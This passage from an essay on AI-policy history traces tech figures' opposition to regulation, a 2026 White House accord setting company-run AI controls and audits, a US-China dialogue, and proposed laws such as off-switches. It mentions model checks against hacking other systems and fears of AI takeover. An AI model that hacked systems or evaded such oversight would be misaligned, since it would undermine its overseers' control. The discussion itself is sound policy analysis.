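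Peter Thiel, an early funder of the Singularity Institute, now treats its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as an opponent. In a June 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, he argued that people usually answer existential risks with plans for world government, and that controlling AI this way would mean supervising every computer. He presented such a government as the Antichrist, which would win power by promising peace and safety. In lectures that autumn, which *The Washington Post* reported from recordings, he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

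Apart from the theology, his objection is to concentrated power, which MIRI's own treaty writers admit is a danger of their plan. He also told the *Times* that he expected AI to be about as important as the internet, so he has less to fear from leaving it alone and less reason to accept a global authority as protection against a threat he doubts.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was never part of the circle. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023) he argued that AI is mathematics and code and has no wish to kill anyone. He compared its critics to the Baptists and bootleggers who both supported Prohibition. Some critics, like the Baptists, sincerely believe in the danger, while others, like the bootleggers, are executives who expect regulation to protect them from new competitors. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win the AI race. In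 "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder".

The first argument misses the main worry, since Yudkowsky's mannequin machine does not wish to kill anyone either. The bootlegger argument is better, but it also applies to Andreessen, because his firm has invested in start-ups that would bear the costs of regulation. His manifesto also shows the circle's influence, or at least shared sources. Its closing list of heroes includes Kurzweil, Hayek and David Friedman, whom More had recommended to the Extropians in the 1990s.

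### The White House accord and the dialogue with China

As late as June 2026, Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), used the ordinary term "Artificial Intelligence" and credited American leadership partly to a refusal of "overly burdensome regulation". On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

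- controls on models during training and use, including checks that they do not hack other systems;
- an internal team that tests those controls;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord between Trump and six AI companies created no new legal requirements. The companies choose their own auditors and agree on their own standards, and nobody can fine them for failing to comply. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that Trump had called the accord morally binding. The signers conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

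Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised cooperation with companies as an alternative to regulating them. Vance had worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel had paid for much of Vance's Senate campaign. These ties do not show where Vance's opinion came from, since most of his party shares it.

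At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would form its team and hire its auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then. A company that missed these dates would lose some reputation and perhaps the administration's favour, but it would break no law.

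On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The White House explained that current systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists coined the older term. The new usage covers products that companies already sell, whereas the circle had meant machines that did not exist yet. Bostrom's book had made the word familiar, and AI executives had used it for their goals and in the names of their laboratories before officials adopted it. But officials did not adopt the circle's fears, and Trump dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world. In October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay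 Clayton* (2026). Clayton's task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead.

The agreement with China was just as limited. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that day. The Chinese government's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *The Express Tribune*. The two countries planned another exchange by November, but neither promised to limit chips, training runs or research. The reporting channel would help the two governments understand an accident but not prevent one. MIRI had recommended secure channels between officials as an early step towards its treaty, so the announcement was some progress by MIRI's standards.

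Congress may go further. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. It lists proposals ranging from compulsory off-switches to bans on superintelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. The bill thus addresses the process that Good had described as an intelligence explosion 61 years earlier. Any such law would need a Republican president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

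### What changed people's minds

The circle's own members and its later readers have ended up in different places.

| Person | Tie to the early circle | Position on regulating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Katja Grace | Persuaded by Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Probably slow it down |
| Dario Amodei | Contact with the Singularity Institute in 2011 | Transparency laws, then coordinated pacing |
| Sam Altman | Read Bostrom; MIRI's director read his 2015 draft | Has varied; accepted pacing in 2026 |
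| Elon Musk | Read Bostrom | Some oversight since 2014 |
| Robin Hanson | Extropians' list | Liability and insurance, no moratorium |
| Max More | Founded the Extropy Institute | Opposed to restrictions |
| Peter Thiel | Funded the Singularity Institute | Opposed, above all to global control |
| Marc Andreessen | None, but shares some of its reading | Opposed |

The veterans in the table tend to oppose regulation and the people who came later tend to ask for it, though the table covers only eight prominent people and Yudkowsky is a large exception. The different politics of new members may help explain this by having made people easier to persuade later, but did not make them ask for regulation. The membership had already changed by 2011, when about a third of respondents to LessWrong's survey called themselves libertarians and about six in ten chose liberal or socialist. Eleven years later,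 Grace complained that nobody would discuss slowing AI.

ChatGPT came too late to explain why Musk and Altman asked for regulation. It doesn't explain Grace's position either, since she had been arguing with friends for months before she published. It mainly affected people outside the community, such as senators, who had used it themselves and so had a reason to invite Altman. Faster progress in AI had more effect on the community itself. In 2015 Altman thought superhuman machines were probably decades away, while by 2026 the employees feared that AI might soon automate their own research. But Yudkowsky's change of mind suggests that urgency strengthens the case for laws only if people also think a private project will fail.

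Visible incidents probably decided the timing in 2026. Before the Hugging Face attack, Mowshowitz thought it was too early to force a slowdown; afterwards he was less sure. Altman spoke about pacing in response to the breach. But the signers did not mention the attack in their letter, and Anthropic attributed its support to research from the month before. The attack seems to have increased support for an argument people were already making.

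AI's dependence on large data centres made regulation look feasible, whereas a law had seemed useless against the lone hacker in a basement whom Yudkowsky imagined. By 2026 officials had licence records for the chips. Records that a House committee chairman released in November showed approval for nearly 880,000 chips to go to Chinese buyers. The same officials had also investigated a Singapore company for suspected smuggling, so the control is imperfect. But dependence on chips cannot be the only reason regulation looked feasible, because Hibbard proposed watching the factories in 2003 and in 2015 Altman expected a large group to win, years before the modern data centres existed.

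Commercial interest is hardest to judge because it can push either way. A licence protects a large company from small rivals, as Andreessen says, and Altman's 2023 proposal would have applied only to the largest projects. But in 2015 he invested in start-ups and had no AI company to protect. Two years after asking for licences he opposed approval requirements, which fits a company that wanted to release products quickly. Critics also accuse Amodei of acting from commercial interest. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge because Amodei is candid about opposing arguments, but a self-interested writer can also be candid, so this is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that Amodei and the employees asked for tools that could slow their own companies. However, they asked only for the tools, and a company loses nothing by supporting a rule that does not yet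 exist.
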